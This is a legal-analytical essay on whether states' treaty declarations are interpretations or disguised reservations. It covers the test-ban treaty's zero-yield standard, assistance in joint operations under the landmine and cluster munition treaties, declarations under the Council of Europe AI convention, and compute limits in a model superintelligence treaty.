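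The point about espionage is a reasonable interpretation of "technical", but Article IV contains no basis for a phase-out. A party can also use information from national technical means to support a request for an on-site inspection. If Iran meant that it could refuse an inspection based on another state's satellite images, it was trying to reduce its duty under Article IV, which would be a forbidden reservation. Iran did not claim a right to refuse, since it said only what other states should do, but the text would give it an argument to use later.

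In the third part, Iran expressed its "strong reservation" about the treaty's list of regional groups, which places Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. Lebanon used similar words in 2005. Israel replied in January 1997, calling Iran's statement a "reservation" that was incompatible with the treaty, and urged the other signatories to reject it. The Dutch database records no objections, but the United Nations prints Israel's reply in a footnote. Iran's statement is probably not a reservation, although both governments used the word. Iran predicted trouble in forming the treaty's executive council, but it did not exclude or modify any of its own obligations. Diplomats often use "reservations" to mean misgivings.

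China's declaration is mostly a list of appeals to other nuclear powers, for example to give up first use of nuclear weapons. Like Iran, China opposed the use of espionage in verification. It also said that until nuclear disarmament, its "supreme national interests" required it to ensure the "safety, reliability and effectiveness" of its nuclear weapons. This is compatible with the treaty, because a state can maintain its weapons without nuclear explosions. The phrase about supreme interests resembles the treaty's withdrawal clause, perhaps deliberately. If so, China was hinting that it might leave the treaty, not claiming that it could test while remaining a party.

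Germany made a declaration that bears more directly on the test-ban treaty's central term, "nuclear explosion". It said that nobody should ever interpret the treaty so as to prevent research on controlled nuclear fusion. Some fusion research uses lasers to ignite a tiny pellet of fuel, releasing a burst of nuclear energy that a very literal reader could call a nuclear explosion. Germany sensibly ruled out that reading, and no other state seems to have contested its declaration.

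### The dispute over very low-yield tests

The test-ban treaty does not define "nuclear explosion" or set a minimum size. This avoided an argument over a threshold, but left open whether the ban covers experiments that release very little nuclear energy.

The usual dividing line is whether the chain reaction sustains itself. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress nuclear material with ordinary explosives, but each generation of splitting atoms produces fewer splits than the last, so the reaction dies out. In a supercritical experiment, each generation produces more splits, so the reaction grows, even if the scientists arrange for it to stop early. Experts call supercritical tests that release only a tiny amount of energy "hydronuclear".

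According to Deep Cuts, which cites US State Department fact sheets, the negotiators agreed that the CTBT prohibits any "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction". This "zero-yield" standard bans hydronuclear tests but allows subcritical experiments. Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT share this understanding.

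None of the five recorded it in a declaration to the depositary. Only China made one, and it does not mention yield. As with the American answers on nuclear sharing, other signatories have to rely largely on what one government has published about private talks. A joint interpretive declaration in 1996 would have required little of the five and given all signatories a text to cite.

If one of the five powers now ratified the CTBT and declared that "nuclear explosion" excludes hydronuclear tests, other governments would have good reason to treat the declaration as a disguised reservation. The treaty bans "any" nuclear explosion, and the declaring state had apparently agreed to zero yield during the negotiations. The words alone leave some room for the state's reading, since people do not normally call an energy release that would barely damage a steel container an "explosion". The case for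 treating the declaration as a reservation would be weaker if the state had no part in the five powers' understanding.

The main accusation in 2026 does not depend on this question. In February, the US official Thomas DiNanno said that China had conducted a "yield-producing test" on 22 June 2020 (Baird Maritime). The United States alleges that China hid the test by detonating the device in a large underground chamber, which weakens the seismic signal. Later in February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a recording from a seismic station in Kazakhstan (VCDNP 2026). The alleged yield was equivalent to ten tons of conventional explosive. A test of that size would be a nuclear explosion on any ordinary meaning of the words, so the two governments dispute whether it happened, not how to classify it.

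Kimball says the available seismic data are inconclusive. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia and China both deny conducting tests. The treaty's monitoring system is operating provisionally, but inspections of suspected sites under the treaty cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

The governments are discussing other ways to verify compliance with the zero-yield standard. In May, France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed talks among the five nuclear-weapon states on detecting tests of any yield, to ensure that those states keep to the standard. CNN reported in October that the United States and China were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Chinese officials denied proposing such visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks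 Denuclearization* (2026). Officials from the five states met in New York in the week of 5 October but published no results. On 8 October, Yeaw told a UN side event that the treaty's verification system could not enforce zero yield, but acknowledged that the five had agreed on that standard during the negotiations.

American policy could still weaken the zero-yield standard. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary later said that this would not involve nuclear explosions. But Yeaw said in February that the phrase "presumes a response to a prior standard" and pointed to China and Russia for that standard, according to the Star Tribune. If the United States conducts small supercritical tests because it believes the others do, it will be harder to maintain that the five share a zero-yield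 understanding. American practice alone would not change the treaty's meaning, however, because the other signatories, most of which have ratified the treaty, would not have agreed to the change.

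## Declarations about assisting allies under the landmine and cluster munition treaties

Several governments used declarations under the landmine and cluster munition treaties to avoid responsibility for what their allies do. Most of the disputed statements under the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties concerned weapons, trade or inspections instead.

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, or Ottawa Convention, prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits weapons that scatter bomblets over a wide area, where unexploded ones can kill civilians years later. The United States has joined neither treaty, but most of its NATO allies have joined at least one. A British officer in a joint headquarters may therefore work beside American colleagues who are free to use weapons that Britain has given up.

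Article 1(1)(c) of the Mine Ban Convention forbids a party ever "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the Convention prohibits its parties from doing (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, 2000). The same article of the cluster munitions treaty, published by the United Nations, is almost identical but omits "in any way". Article 19 of each treaty forbids reservations to its articles.

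Neither treaty defines "assist". If the word covers anything that makes an ally's campaign easier, it covers much ordinary military work. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that Canadians would rarely call in cluster munitions themselves, and that problems were more likely to arise from sharing intelligence, serving in a multinational headquarters and taking part in supply chains.

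### Four declarations on joint operations

The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* shows that seven states attached declarations about joint operations to the Mine Ban Convention: Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Montenegro, Poland, Serbia and the United Kingdom. All seven presented their declarations as "understandings". The table compares four of the declarations.

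| State and year | Activity its forces may join | Must the operation be lawful? | What joining "by itself" is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1997 | "operations, exercises or other military activity" | Yes | "assistance, encouragement or inducement" |
| United Kingdom, 1998 | "the planning or execution of" the same activities | Not stated | "assistance, encouragement or inducement" |
| Australia, 1999 | The same activities as Canada | Yes | "in violation of the Convention" |
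| Czech Republic, 1999 | The same as the United Kingdom | Not stated | "assistance, encouragement or inducement" |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic referred to "mere participation". Poland used the British wording when it ratified in 2012, but has since withdrawn from the Convention. Australia left out "mere" and added its own definitions of several terms. It would interpret "assist" to mean "actual and direct physical participation" in a prohibited activity, but not "permissible indirect support such as the provision of security" for foreign personnel engaged in that activity.

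### Taking part and helping

The claim that mere participation is not assistance is an interpretation under the ordinary test of intended legal effect. Article 1(1)(c) forbids helping someone do something prohibited, so a state can reasonably distinguish helping with mine-laying from helping an ally that lays mines. A Czech field hospital does not help anyone lay mines merely because American engineers are laying them in another valley. The article's phrase "in any way" widens the kinds of help that count, but the help must still contribute to something prohibited. The words "by itself" in the declaration also allow for the possibility that a particular act of participation could be prohibited assistance.

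The British and Czech reference to "planning" is less clear. It could mean planning a campaign in which an ally uses mines, or planning the minefields themselves. An officer who chose where an ally should put its mines would be helping the ally use them.

Britain later ruled out most of the second meaning. Human Rights Watch's *The Prohibition on Assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)* (2009) reports that in 2004 the British defence ministry said its forces could not plan the use of mines with others, train others to use them, request them, or provide security or transport for them. The ministry added that any interpretation would take account of the military realities of the battlefield at the time, which gives commanders some room to argue about what is prohibited.

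Canada had given its forces similar orders in 1998. They could serve in a multinational staff but could not plan the use of mines, and Canada would not agree to rules of engagement that authorised a combined force to use mines. Its statute, published by the Department of Justice Canada, permits joint operations if a person's participation "does not amount to active assistance". The word "active" may protect a Canadian soldier from prosecution at home, but it cannot narrow Canada's duty under the treaty, which forbids assistance "in any way".

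Australia's definition of "assist" goes further than a claim about mere participation, because it would allow Australian soldiers to guard an ally's engineers while they laid mines. Guarding people so that they can finish a job is help in the ordinary sense. The definition would also make the ban on assistance nearly redundant, since someone who physically takes part in laying a mine is already using it, and Article 1(1)(a) separately forbids use. Australia claimed to owe less than the text requires, so this part of its declaration looks like a disguised reservation, and Article 19 forbids reservations.

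Australia exempted only "permissible" support, but it named the provision of security as an example. It is therefore hard to argue that the declaration exempts nothing if guarding mine-layers is impermissible. A statement under a no-reservations clause is presumed not to be a reservation, but that presumption helps only where real doubt remains, and there is little here.

Australia was more cautious outside its declaration. Section 7(3) of the Parliament of Australia's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Act 1998* (1998), from the month before the declaration, protects people who merely take part in combined operations. When explaining the bill, Foreign Minister Alexander Downer said that this gave no defence to someone who carried out a prohibited act. In 2003 the Australian embassy in Washington said that Australia would not take part in planning or carrying out activities related to mine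 use in joint operations. According to the Australian Government (2006), its forces in a coalition may not do anything prohibited by the Convention, the Act or the declaration. This leaves open whether they may guard mine-layers, because the declaration contains the disputed definition.

Other parts of the Australian text are easier to defend. Australia said that "use" does not include an incidental benefit from someone else's mines. Even New Zealand, which treats providing cover for mine-layers as assistance, accepts incidental benefit, because it could not prevent this when its troops served under foreign command. Australia also excluded munitions that a soldier detonates by command, which follows from the Convention's definition of a mine. But its exclusion of temporarily occupied territory from areas under its "jurisdiction or control" is doubtful, since an occupying force normally controls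 the territory.

### How the other parties responded

The UN record contains no objection to any of the seven declarations. Other parties mostly responded by stating their own interpretations, and Brazil's was the broadest. Brazil argued that a joint operation is illegal if a party gets direct military benefit from an ally's mines, even if the party's own troops lay none. It said a narrower reading of "assist" would leave "a serious and unfortunate loophole". This was close to what the Guide calls an opposition, because Brazil disputed the narrower reading without calling any declaration a reservation.

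According to Human Rights Watch, 43 parties, including Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom, had said by 2009 that they would not take part in planning or carrying out activities related to mine use in joint operations. It also described a general but informal understanding that parties may not request mines, train others to use them, knowingly benefit from them, or provide security, storage or transport for them. The point about security directly contradicts Australia's example.

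Human Rights Watch campaigned for the ban and may have made the agreement sound wider than it was. Germany, which had filed no declaration, said in 2004 that it saw no merit in "defining behavior which it knows it cannot live up to". It mentioned its arrangements for protecting the storage sites of allied forces stationed in Germany.

The parties tried to produce a common text before their first review conference. In 2003 the Austrian and Peruvian chairs of the responsible committee recommended further exchanges "with a view to developing common understandings" (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Final Report*, 2003). The next chairs, from Mexico and the Netherlands, circulated an informal paper on Articles 1 to 3.

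The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Meeting Report* (2004) shows how governments responded to the paper that June. Mexico wanted stronger language on Article 1, and New Zealand warned that failing to find common ground could weaken the Convention. Germany said that parts of the paper would amend the Convention rather than implement it. Japan feared that additional rules would discourage other states from joining, and France also rejected the paper. Australia doubted that the parties could achieve more on Article 1 and found the phrase "direct military benefit" unclear. Britain was more hopeful, but wanted the text to reflect what states did in practice.

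The conference met in Nairobi later that year and did not settle the question. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final Report* (2004) notes only that the parties had "discussed" the ban on assistance and how they understood it in joint operations. The parties' practice therefore overlapped a good deal, but they had no agreed interpretation. This may have suited the objecting governments, since each could apply its own reading.

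### How Article 21 moved the issue into the treaty

At the June 2004 meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recalled a case in which states had settled a disputed word more successfully. An earlier protocol covered mines "primarily" designed to explode when a person came near, and that word gave governments an excuse to relabel some mines as anti-vehicle weapons. More than twenty states made an interpretive statement limiting the effect of "primarily", and nobody opposed it. The Mine Ban Convention's drafters then wrote that understanding into their definition.

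The negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty also addressed joint operations in its text. Human Rights Watch's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2008), a memorandum to the final conference, defended the draft's ban on assistance as an essential part of a modern weapons treaty. Some governments worried that routine work in combined operations might violate the ban. According to the ICRC, the negotiators added Article 21 to address this concern.

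Under Article 21(2), a party must inform allies outside the treaty of its obligations and make its best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Article 21(3) begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1" and allows parties and their personnel to engage in military cooperation and operations with states outside the treaty that might do what it forbids.

Under Article 21(4), this permission does not allow a party to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions itself, or to expressly request their use "in cases where the choice of munitions used is within its exclusive control".

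### Exception or clarification

Canada reads Article 21 as a broad exception. According to openparliament.ca, a Canadian military lawyer told parliamentarians that paragraph 4 is "an exhaustive list" of what the treaty prohibits in combined operations. Assistance is not on the list, so on this view a Canadian officer could pass on intelligence for an ally's cluster munition strike. The officer could also request the strike if the ally had some say in choosing the weapon.

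Campaigners reject this reading. The Cluster Munition Coalition, in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Interpretive Issues* (2011), called the article "a clarification not an exception". They argue that it allows a party to take part in joint operations, but that the ban on assistance still applies "under any circumstances". They also argue that an article requiring parties to discourage the use of cluster munitions cannot sensibly let them encourage it. Human Rights Watch's *Q&A* (2010) adds that an exception would undermine the treaty's purpose of ending the suffering these weapons cause.

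The wording supports Canada's interpretation more than the campaigners acknowledge. Drafters normally write "notwithstanding" when they want one rule to override another, and the word would be unnecessary if Article 1 already permitted everything that paragraph 3 permits. The limited ban on requests would also be odd if Article 1 still forbade all encouragement. A government can sincerely urge an ally not to use a weapon, fail to persuade it, and continue fighting beside it.

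Paragraph 4 lists things that paragraph 3 does not authorise, but an act missing from that list is not necessarily lawful. Paragraph 3 authorises "military cooperation and operations", which need not include help aimed at a particular prohibited strike. It is probably best read as a limited exception. On that reading, a staff officer or driver whose ordinary work happens to contribute to an ally's strike does not put the state in breach. An officer who knowingly supplies the targets for a cluster munition attack is harder to fit within the exception, especially when the same state must try to discourage the attack. The ICRC seems to take a similar position, saying that cooperation may continue despite the risk that a party will be "associated with" the use of these weapons.

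Few governments have taken a side in a formal declaration. Of the statements in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, only the Holy See's addresses Article 21. The Holy See declared in 2008 that joint operations "do not imply, in any way, a suspension of the obligations" under the treaty. This supports the campaigners' reading, although the Holy See did not explain what counts as assistance. Its statement is plainly an interpretive declaration, because it claimed no exemption for itself.

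Canada had said it adopted the text on the basis of its own understanding of paragraph 4, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Adopting a text does not bind a state, however conditional Canada's statement sounds, and the declarations Canada filed in 2015 concern only Palestine's status. No state that had made a mine-ban declaration on joint operations filed one about Article 21. These states presumably thought the text now gave them enough protection.

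If Australia had repeated its definition of "assist" when it joined the cluster munitions treaty, the case for calling that definition a reservation would have been much weaker, because Article 21 makes a narrow reading of the assistance ban arguable. The drawback of addressing the issue in the treaty text is that every party gets the latitude to read the ban narrowly, including those that never asked for it, and nobody can object to the article as a reservation. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same drawback.

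The compromise also did not settle the main disagreement. Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention* records that in June 2025 a British parliamentarian asked the government whether it was certain that Human Rights Watch had misread Article 21. The parliamentarian called the article a "carve-out" and doubted that it would withstand a legal challenge.

### Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Convention

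In July 2025, Ukraine notified the depositary that it had decided "to suspend the operation" of the Mine Ban Convention (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025). It was claiming that it could stop performing the whole treaty for a time, rather than proposing a meaning for "assist", "use" or any other term. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* files the notice as a "reservation", although Ukraine sent it almost twenty years after ratifying. The notice's validity depends on whether the treaty or general law allows suspension, not on how Article 1 is interpreted. Ukraine's foreign ministry had argued that nobody could have foreseen Russia's full-scale invasion when Ukraine joined, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's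 Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) responds that the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental changes of circumstances does not apply to armed conflict. Under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Convention, a party at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends, whereas suspension would have released Ukraine immediately. Switzerland and a few other states formally objected that the suspension was inadmissible, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* reports. In December 2025, the meeting of the parties concluded that the Convention does not permit suspension, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*.

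## Declarations under the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves the treatment of private companies partly open and requires each party to declare which of two approaches it will take. Parties to the cluster munitions treaty, by contrast, can use the latitude in Article 21 without declaring how they interpret the article.

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

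### One permitted reservation and one compulsory declaration

Under the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), parties must keep activities "within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Chapters II to VI contain most of the specific duties. For example, parties must take measures on transparency, discrimination and privacy, make remedies available for human rights violations, and have a system for identifying and reducing risks.

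Under Article 3(1)(a), each party applies the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) covers other private actors, including most companies that build or sell AI. For these, a party must "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's object and purpose. When it signs or joins, it must also declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may amend the declaration at any time. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova traces the way the treaty covers public and private actors to its having been negotiated in the Council of Europe.

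Article 34 allows only one reservation, which is for federal states. A federal state may limit its obligations to what fits the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states, as long as the convention applies to the central government. The United States, Canada and Switzerland are federations and have signed, but none had used this option by October 2026. The European Union apparently cannot use it, because Articles 33 and 34 refer only to states, while Article 32, on territory, refers to "Any State or the European Union". So if a declaration by the Union turned out to be a reservation, the convention would forbid it.

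### Who has joined

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău. An October 2026 copy of the Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories and only one ratification, the Union's (Overheid.nl, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*). Even if four more signatories had ratified that month, the convention would not have entered into force until 2027.

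The Dutch database shows Britain and Norway only as signatories and does not list France at all. Some web pages give a different account. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) wrongly stated that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025, with Britain, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it.

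France is absent because the member states' ministers concluded, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), that the convention overlaps so much with Union law that only the Union should become a party. The Union's 27 members therefore cannot supply the missing ratifications unless that policy changes. At least three of those ratifications must come from Council of Europe states outside the Union, such as Norway, Ukraine or Britain.

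Until the convention is in force, its duties do not bind the Union or anyone else. But the declarations already show how governments use the choice that Article 3(1)(b) gives them.

### Choosing, describing and substituting

The Guide distinguishes three kinds of statement that can look alike in a depositary's notice. Suppose the poison treaty lets each party destroy its stocks either by burning them or by converting them into a harmless compound, and requires each party to announce its method. A state that announces conversion is choosing an option the treaty offers. Guideline 1.5.3, as the Centre for International Law reproduces it, places such a statement outside the Guide's scope, so the rules on reservations do not apply to it.

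If the state adds that its environment ministry will run the conversion plant, it is only describing domestic implementation, which guideline 1.5.2 also excludes from the Guide's scope.

If the treaty instead requires burning, the announcement about conversion is a reservation under guideline 1.1.2, even if the state considers conversion just as good. An earlier draft by the International Law Commission covered a method "different from but equivalent to" the one in the treaty. The final text refers instead to a method that whoever makes the statement considers equivalent. The change lets other governments classify the statement without first settling whether the two methods are equivalent, which might require expert chemists.

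Whether a declaration under the AI convention is interpretive or a disguised reservation therefore depends mostly on how much freedom the convention gives its parties.

The convention gives parties considerable discretion over how to implement it. Article 1(2) requires "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", which parties should adjust to the severity and probability of harm. Parties may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law can be enough. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the duty concerning private actors is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and a party may use administrative or even voluntary measures. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, as stated in its opening paragraphs, but this part of it fits the text. Because the convention leaves the method of implementation open, a state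 can hardly replace the convention's method with its own.

### Norway and Ukraine choose differently

Only three of the 21 signatories had made declarations by October 2026. The others, including Britain, Japan and the United States, can still do so when they ratify.

| Party | Occasion | Approach to private actors | Means named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Signature, 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI | None |
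| Ukraine | Signature, 15 May 2025 | "other appropriate measures" | None |
| European Union | Ratification, 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI to certain activities in the Union | The AI Act, with other Union law that "may also apply" |

Norway's declaration is a very clear example of guideline 1.5.3. In a single sentence, Norway undertakes to apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. It attached no limits and did not mention its own legislation, so it could not cite the declaration in its defence if Norwegian law turned out to leave a gap.

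Ukraine took the other option and declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" concerning private entities, consistent with the convention's object and purpose, but it did not identify any of them. The text asks a party to say which of the two approaches it will take, and Ukraine did. One could object that a party also has to declare *how* it will carry out its duty, and that Ukraine only repeated the convention's words. According to the Council of Europe, the purpose of the declaration is "legal certainty and transparency", and the other parties learn almost nothing about Ukraine's plans. More detail should follow in the report that each party owes within two years of joining.

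Ukraine takes on less than Norway does, but its choice is not a reservation, because it only declined to opt in to a rule. In 2000 the International Law Commission distinguished opt-in clauses, under which a rule binds only the states that accept it, from opt-out clauses. A state that uses an opt-out clause, like the one on old samples in the High Seas Treaty, makes an authorised reservation.

Chapters II to VI do not bind a party by default where ordinary private actors are concerned, so Ukraine has not excluded any obligation. It still has the basic duty to address the risks, which no choice under Article 3(1)(b) removes. Article 36 lists declarations under Article 3(1)(b) separately from reservations, which supports the view that they are different. If choosing "other appropriate measures" were a reservation, Article 34 would prohibit it even though Article 3 allows it.

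The drafters seem to have regarded the second option as a starting point for some governments. According to the explanatory report, they expected that the approach of any party not applying the chapters to private actors would "develop over time". The text lets parties amend their declarations in either direction, so Ukraine could move to Norway's position or Norway to Ukraine's.

### Ukraine's occupied territory

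Ukraine also declared that the convention will not apply to territory under Russian occupation until the aggression ends, Ukraine regains full control of its border, and constitutional order returns. Excluding a territory is normally a reservation, but Article 32(1), which Ukraine cited, lets a state specify the territories to which the convention applies, and naming the excluded areas instead has the same effect. Ukraine also has little ability to regulate AI companies in places it does not control.

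The Dutch database Overheid.nl files the Ukrainian and European statements under "added reservation" in its English log, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. This archival heading has no bearing on the statements' legal character.

### The Union's declaration as an invited choice

When it ratified the convention, the European Union declared that it "will apply the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. It will do this by implementing its AI Act, a regulation adopted in June 2024. Other Union law "may also apply" and contribute to this. In a second declaration, the Union said the convention applies wherever the Union's founding treaties apply.

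The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits a few practices, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants, and applies far fewer to most others. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models.

There is a strong case that the Union did only what Article 3(1)(b) required. Each party must declare how it intends to carry out its duty, and the Union chose the more demanding approach and named the law it would use, the AI Act. On this view, the first half of the sentence is a choice under guideline 1.5.3, and the second half describes domestic implementation under guideline 1.5.2. The Union's declaration was more informative than those of Norway and Ukraine, or those of the European governments that had cited Community law in general under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it named a specific law that anyone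 can look up.

The Act's reliance on levels of risk is also consistent with the convention, which calls for "graduated and differentiated" measures in Article 1(2). Its exemption for systems used exclusively for national security is consistent too, since the convention does not require a party to cover activities related to protecting its national security interests and excludes national defence altogether.

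The Union could also argue that it could have promised less. If it had chosen "other appropriate measures" and named the same Act, nobody could easily have called its declaration a reservation. It would be odd if promising more made the declaration a prohibited reservation.

Because Article 34 prohibits all but one reservation, the presumption in guideline 1.3.3 also favours the Union where real doubt remains.

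### How it could narrow the obligation

Norway will apply the chapters to "activities of private actors", while the Union will apply them to private actors who place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them "in the European Union". The difficulty is that the Union's list of activities begins when a system reaches the market, but the convention covers the system's whole lifecycle. The Council of Europe gives eight examples of lifecycle activities, including planning and design, collecting data, developing and testing a system, and retiring it.

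This matters less than it first appears because Article 3(3) of the convention exempts most research and development on systems not yet available for use. The AI Act also affects design indirectly, since a company that wants to sell a high-risk system has to build it to meet the Act's requirements. But the research exemption is temporary. According to the explanatory report, systems that later become available should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development".

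A company in Munich could design a system for sorting loan applicants and sell it only in South America. The design work would be part of the system's lifecycle and take place on the Union's territory, but the company would not be placing the system on the Union's market or using it there. The Union seems to have left this company out, while Norway has undertaken to apply the chapters to a similar company in Oslo, at least on a plain reading of its declaration. The Union could answer that a party's human rights duties mostly concern people within its jurisdiction. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns the scope of the convention itself, so Norway could make it too.

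A gap could also appear for systems that the Act does not class as high-risk, because the convention's duties on equality, privacy and remedies do not depend on the Act's categories. If a lightly regulated system leads a company to discriminate against customers because of their race, the Union will have to rely on its discrimination and data protection laws. The Council of the European Union listed these laws, along with rules on online services, political advertising and defective products, when it approved the convention. They probably fill much of the gap. But the Union says in its declaration only that such laws "may" apply, and the ministers found that the convention and the Act coincide "to a large extent" rather than completely.

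The Act can also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In its declaration, the Union cited the Act by its 2024 number and date and did not mention amendments. If the reference includes later amendments, the Union can change what its declaration describes without notifying the other parties, although Article 3(1)(b) requires a party to amend its declaration by the same procedure it used to make it. If the reference covers only the 2024 text, the declaration may come to describe rules that no longer apply. Under either reading, the Union could not postpone its duties under the convention just by postponing the Act.

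### Whether the Act is a means or a ceiling

Whether the declaration is a reservation depends on what the Union thinks it would have to do if the Act and related laws fell short of Chapters II to VI. If it accepts that it would have to pass further laws or take other measures, the Act is only its chosen means of implementing the convention, and the declaration is not a reservation. If it believes that carrying out the Act is enough, whatever the chapters require, it has replaced the convention's duties with its own legislation, which would be a reservation under guideline 1.1.2.

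The strongest evidence for the ceiling is in the ministers' decision. Article 3 provides that the Union shall implement the convention "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant Union law. Read alone, this could mean that the Union will do nothing more. But "exclusively" was probably meant to keep member states from passing separate national laws to implement the convention. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) described the AI Act as fully harmonising the rules, meaning that member states generally may not add their own. The word does not stop the Union from amending the Act or adopting a new law. The Union also left it out of the declaration it sent to the other parties.

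A better objection draws on Thailand's statement, on joining a convention on narcotic drugs, that its own drug law went further than the convention on certain points and that it reserved the right to apply that law. In its 1999 commentary, the International Law Commission considered such a claim mere information if it is accurate. If it is inaccurate, other states may treat it as a reservation. By the same reasoning, the Union's declaration is information as long as the AI Act and related laws carry out the chapters, but other states could treat it as a reservation if they do not.

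Like Horn's theory, this would let a mistake discovered years later determine what kind of statement it had been from the start. A fairer test is whether the Union has insisted on its own law regardless of what the convention means, as France did with its list of seabed areas. The Union has not done so. It promised to apply the chapters and then said how, and "through" more naturally introduces a means than a limit. For the activities it listed, the declaration is therefore best read as a choice to apply the chapters, with a description of how the Union will do so.

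The list is harder to explain that way, because it specifies which activities the Union will cover, and the convention does not let parties choose that. The Union's one further argument rests on guideline 1.5.3, under which a state that accepts an obligation the treaty does not otherwise impose can restrict that acceptance without making a reservation. The International Law Commission compared this to governments accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice for only some disputes. Since the chapters bind a party with respect to private actors only if it chooses to apply them, the Union could argue that it has accepted them only for selling and using AI.

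But the convention joins its two approaches with "either" and "or", and applying the chapters to only some private activities does not fully follow either approach. Even if a party may combine them, it still has a basic duty to address the risks from whatever it leaves out. The Union would then need "other appropriate measures" for the Munich company, and it has not declared any. If it maintained that it owed nothing for such companies, that position would be very hard to distinguish from a reservation.

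Another party could ask the Union about this before the convention enters into force. The Dutch database records no objections to any of the three declarations, and an objection now would probably be premature. A written assurance that the list is not exhaustive would largely settle the matter, as the Philippines' assurance did under the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

### Who would review the declarations

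The convention creates no court. Under Article 29, parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. Article 23 sets up a Conference of the Parties, which is to consider the effects of reservations and of "any declaration made under this Convention", and can recommend how to interpret the text. Few of the treaties that have led to disputes over disguised reservations gave a standing body that task.

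How well it works will depend partly on the voting rules. The parties must adopt the conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. According to the Council of the European Union, the Union will seek 27 votes, one for each of its members. If it fails, the European Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the Union so that it has enough weight. With 27 votes, the Union could outvote the 20 other signatories combined on whether its own declaration fairly describes its duties, if each of them has one vote and the conference decides by simple majority.

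## How understandings could weaken a no-reservations clause in an AI treaty

The Council of Europe's AI convention sets few precise duties, so a declaration can remove little from it. A treaty that capped the scale of AI development would contain exact limits, and some governments would have reason to weaken them through interpretation. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and promised another session by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop rules within two years, without settling whether the rules would be legally binding.

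### The draft agreement and its definitions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt the race towards AI far more capable than humans. Members of its governance team wrote a model treaty with a commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They offer the text as an illustration and call its numbers guesses, so it would be unfair to judge it as finished law, but it contains the kind of definitions that any such treaty would need.

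Under Article I, a party may not develop or seek to develop artificial superintelligence "by any means", or permit activities that materially advance towards it. Since nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the draft also limits training. The limits are in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs of between 10^22 and 10^24, and lets anyone carry out smaller ones. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10^23. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the limit is below what leading developers had already done.

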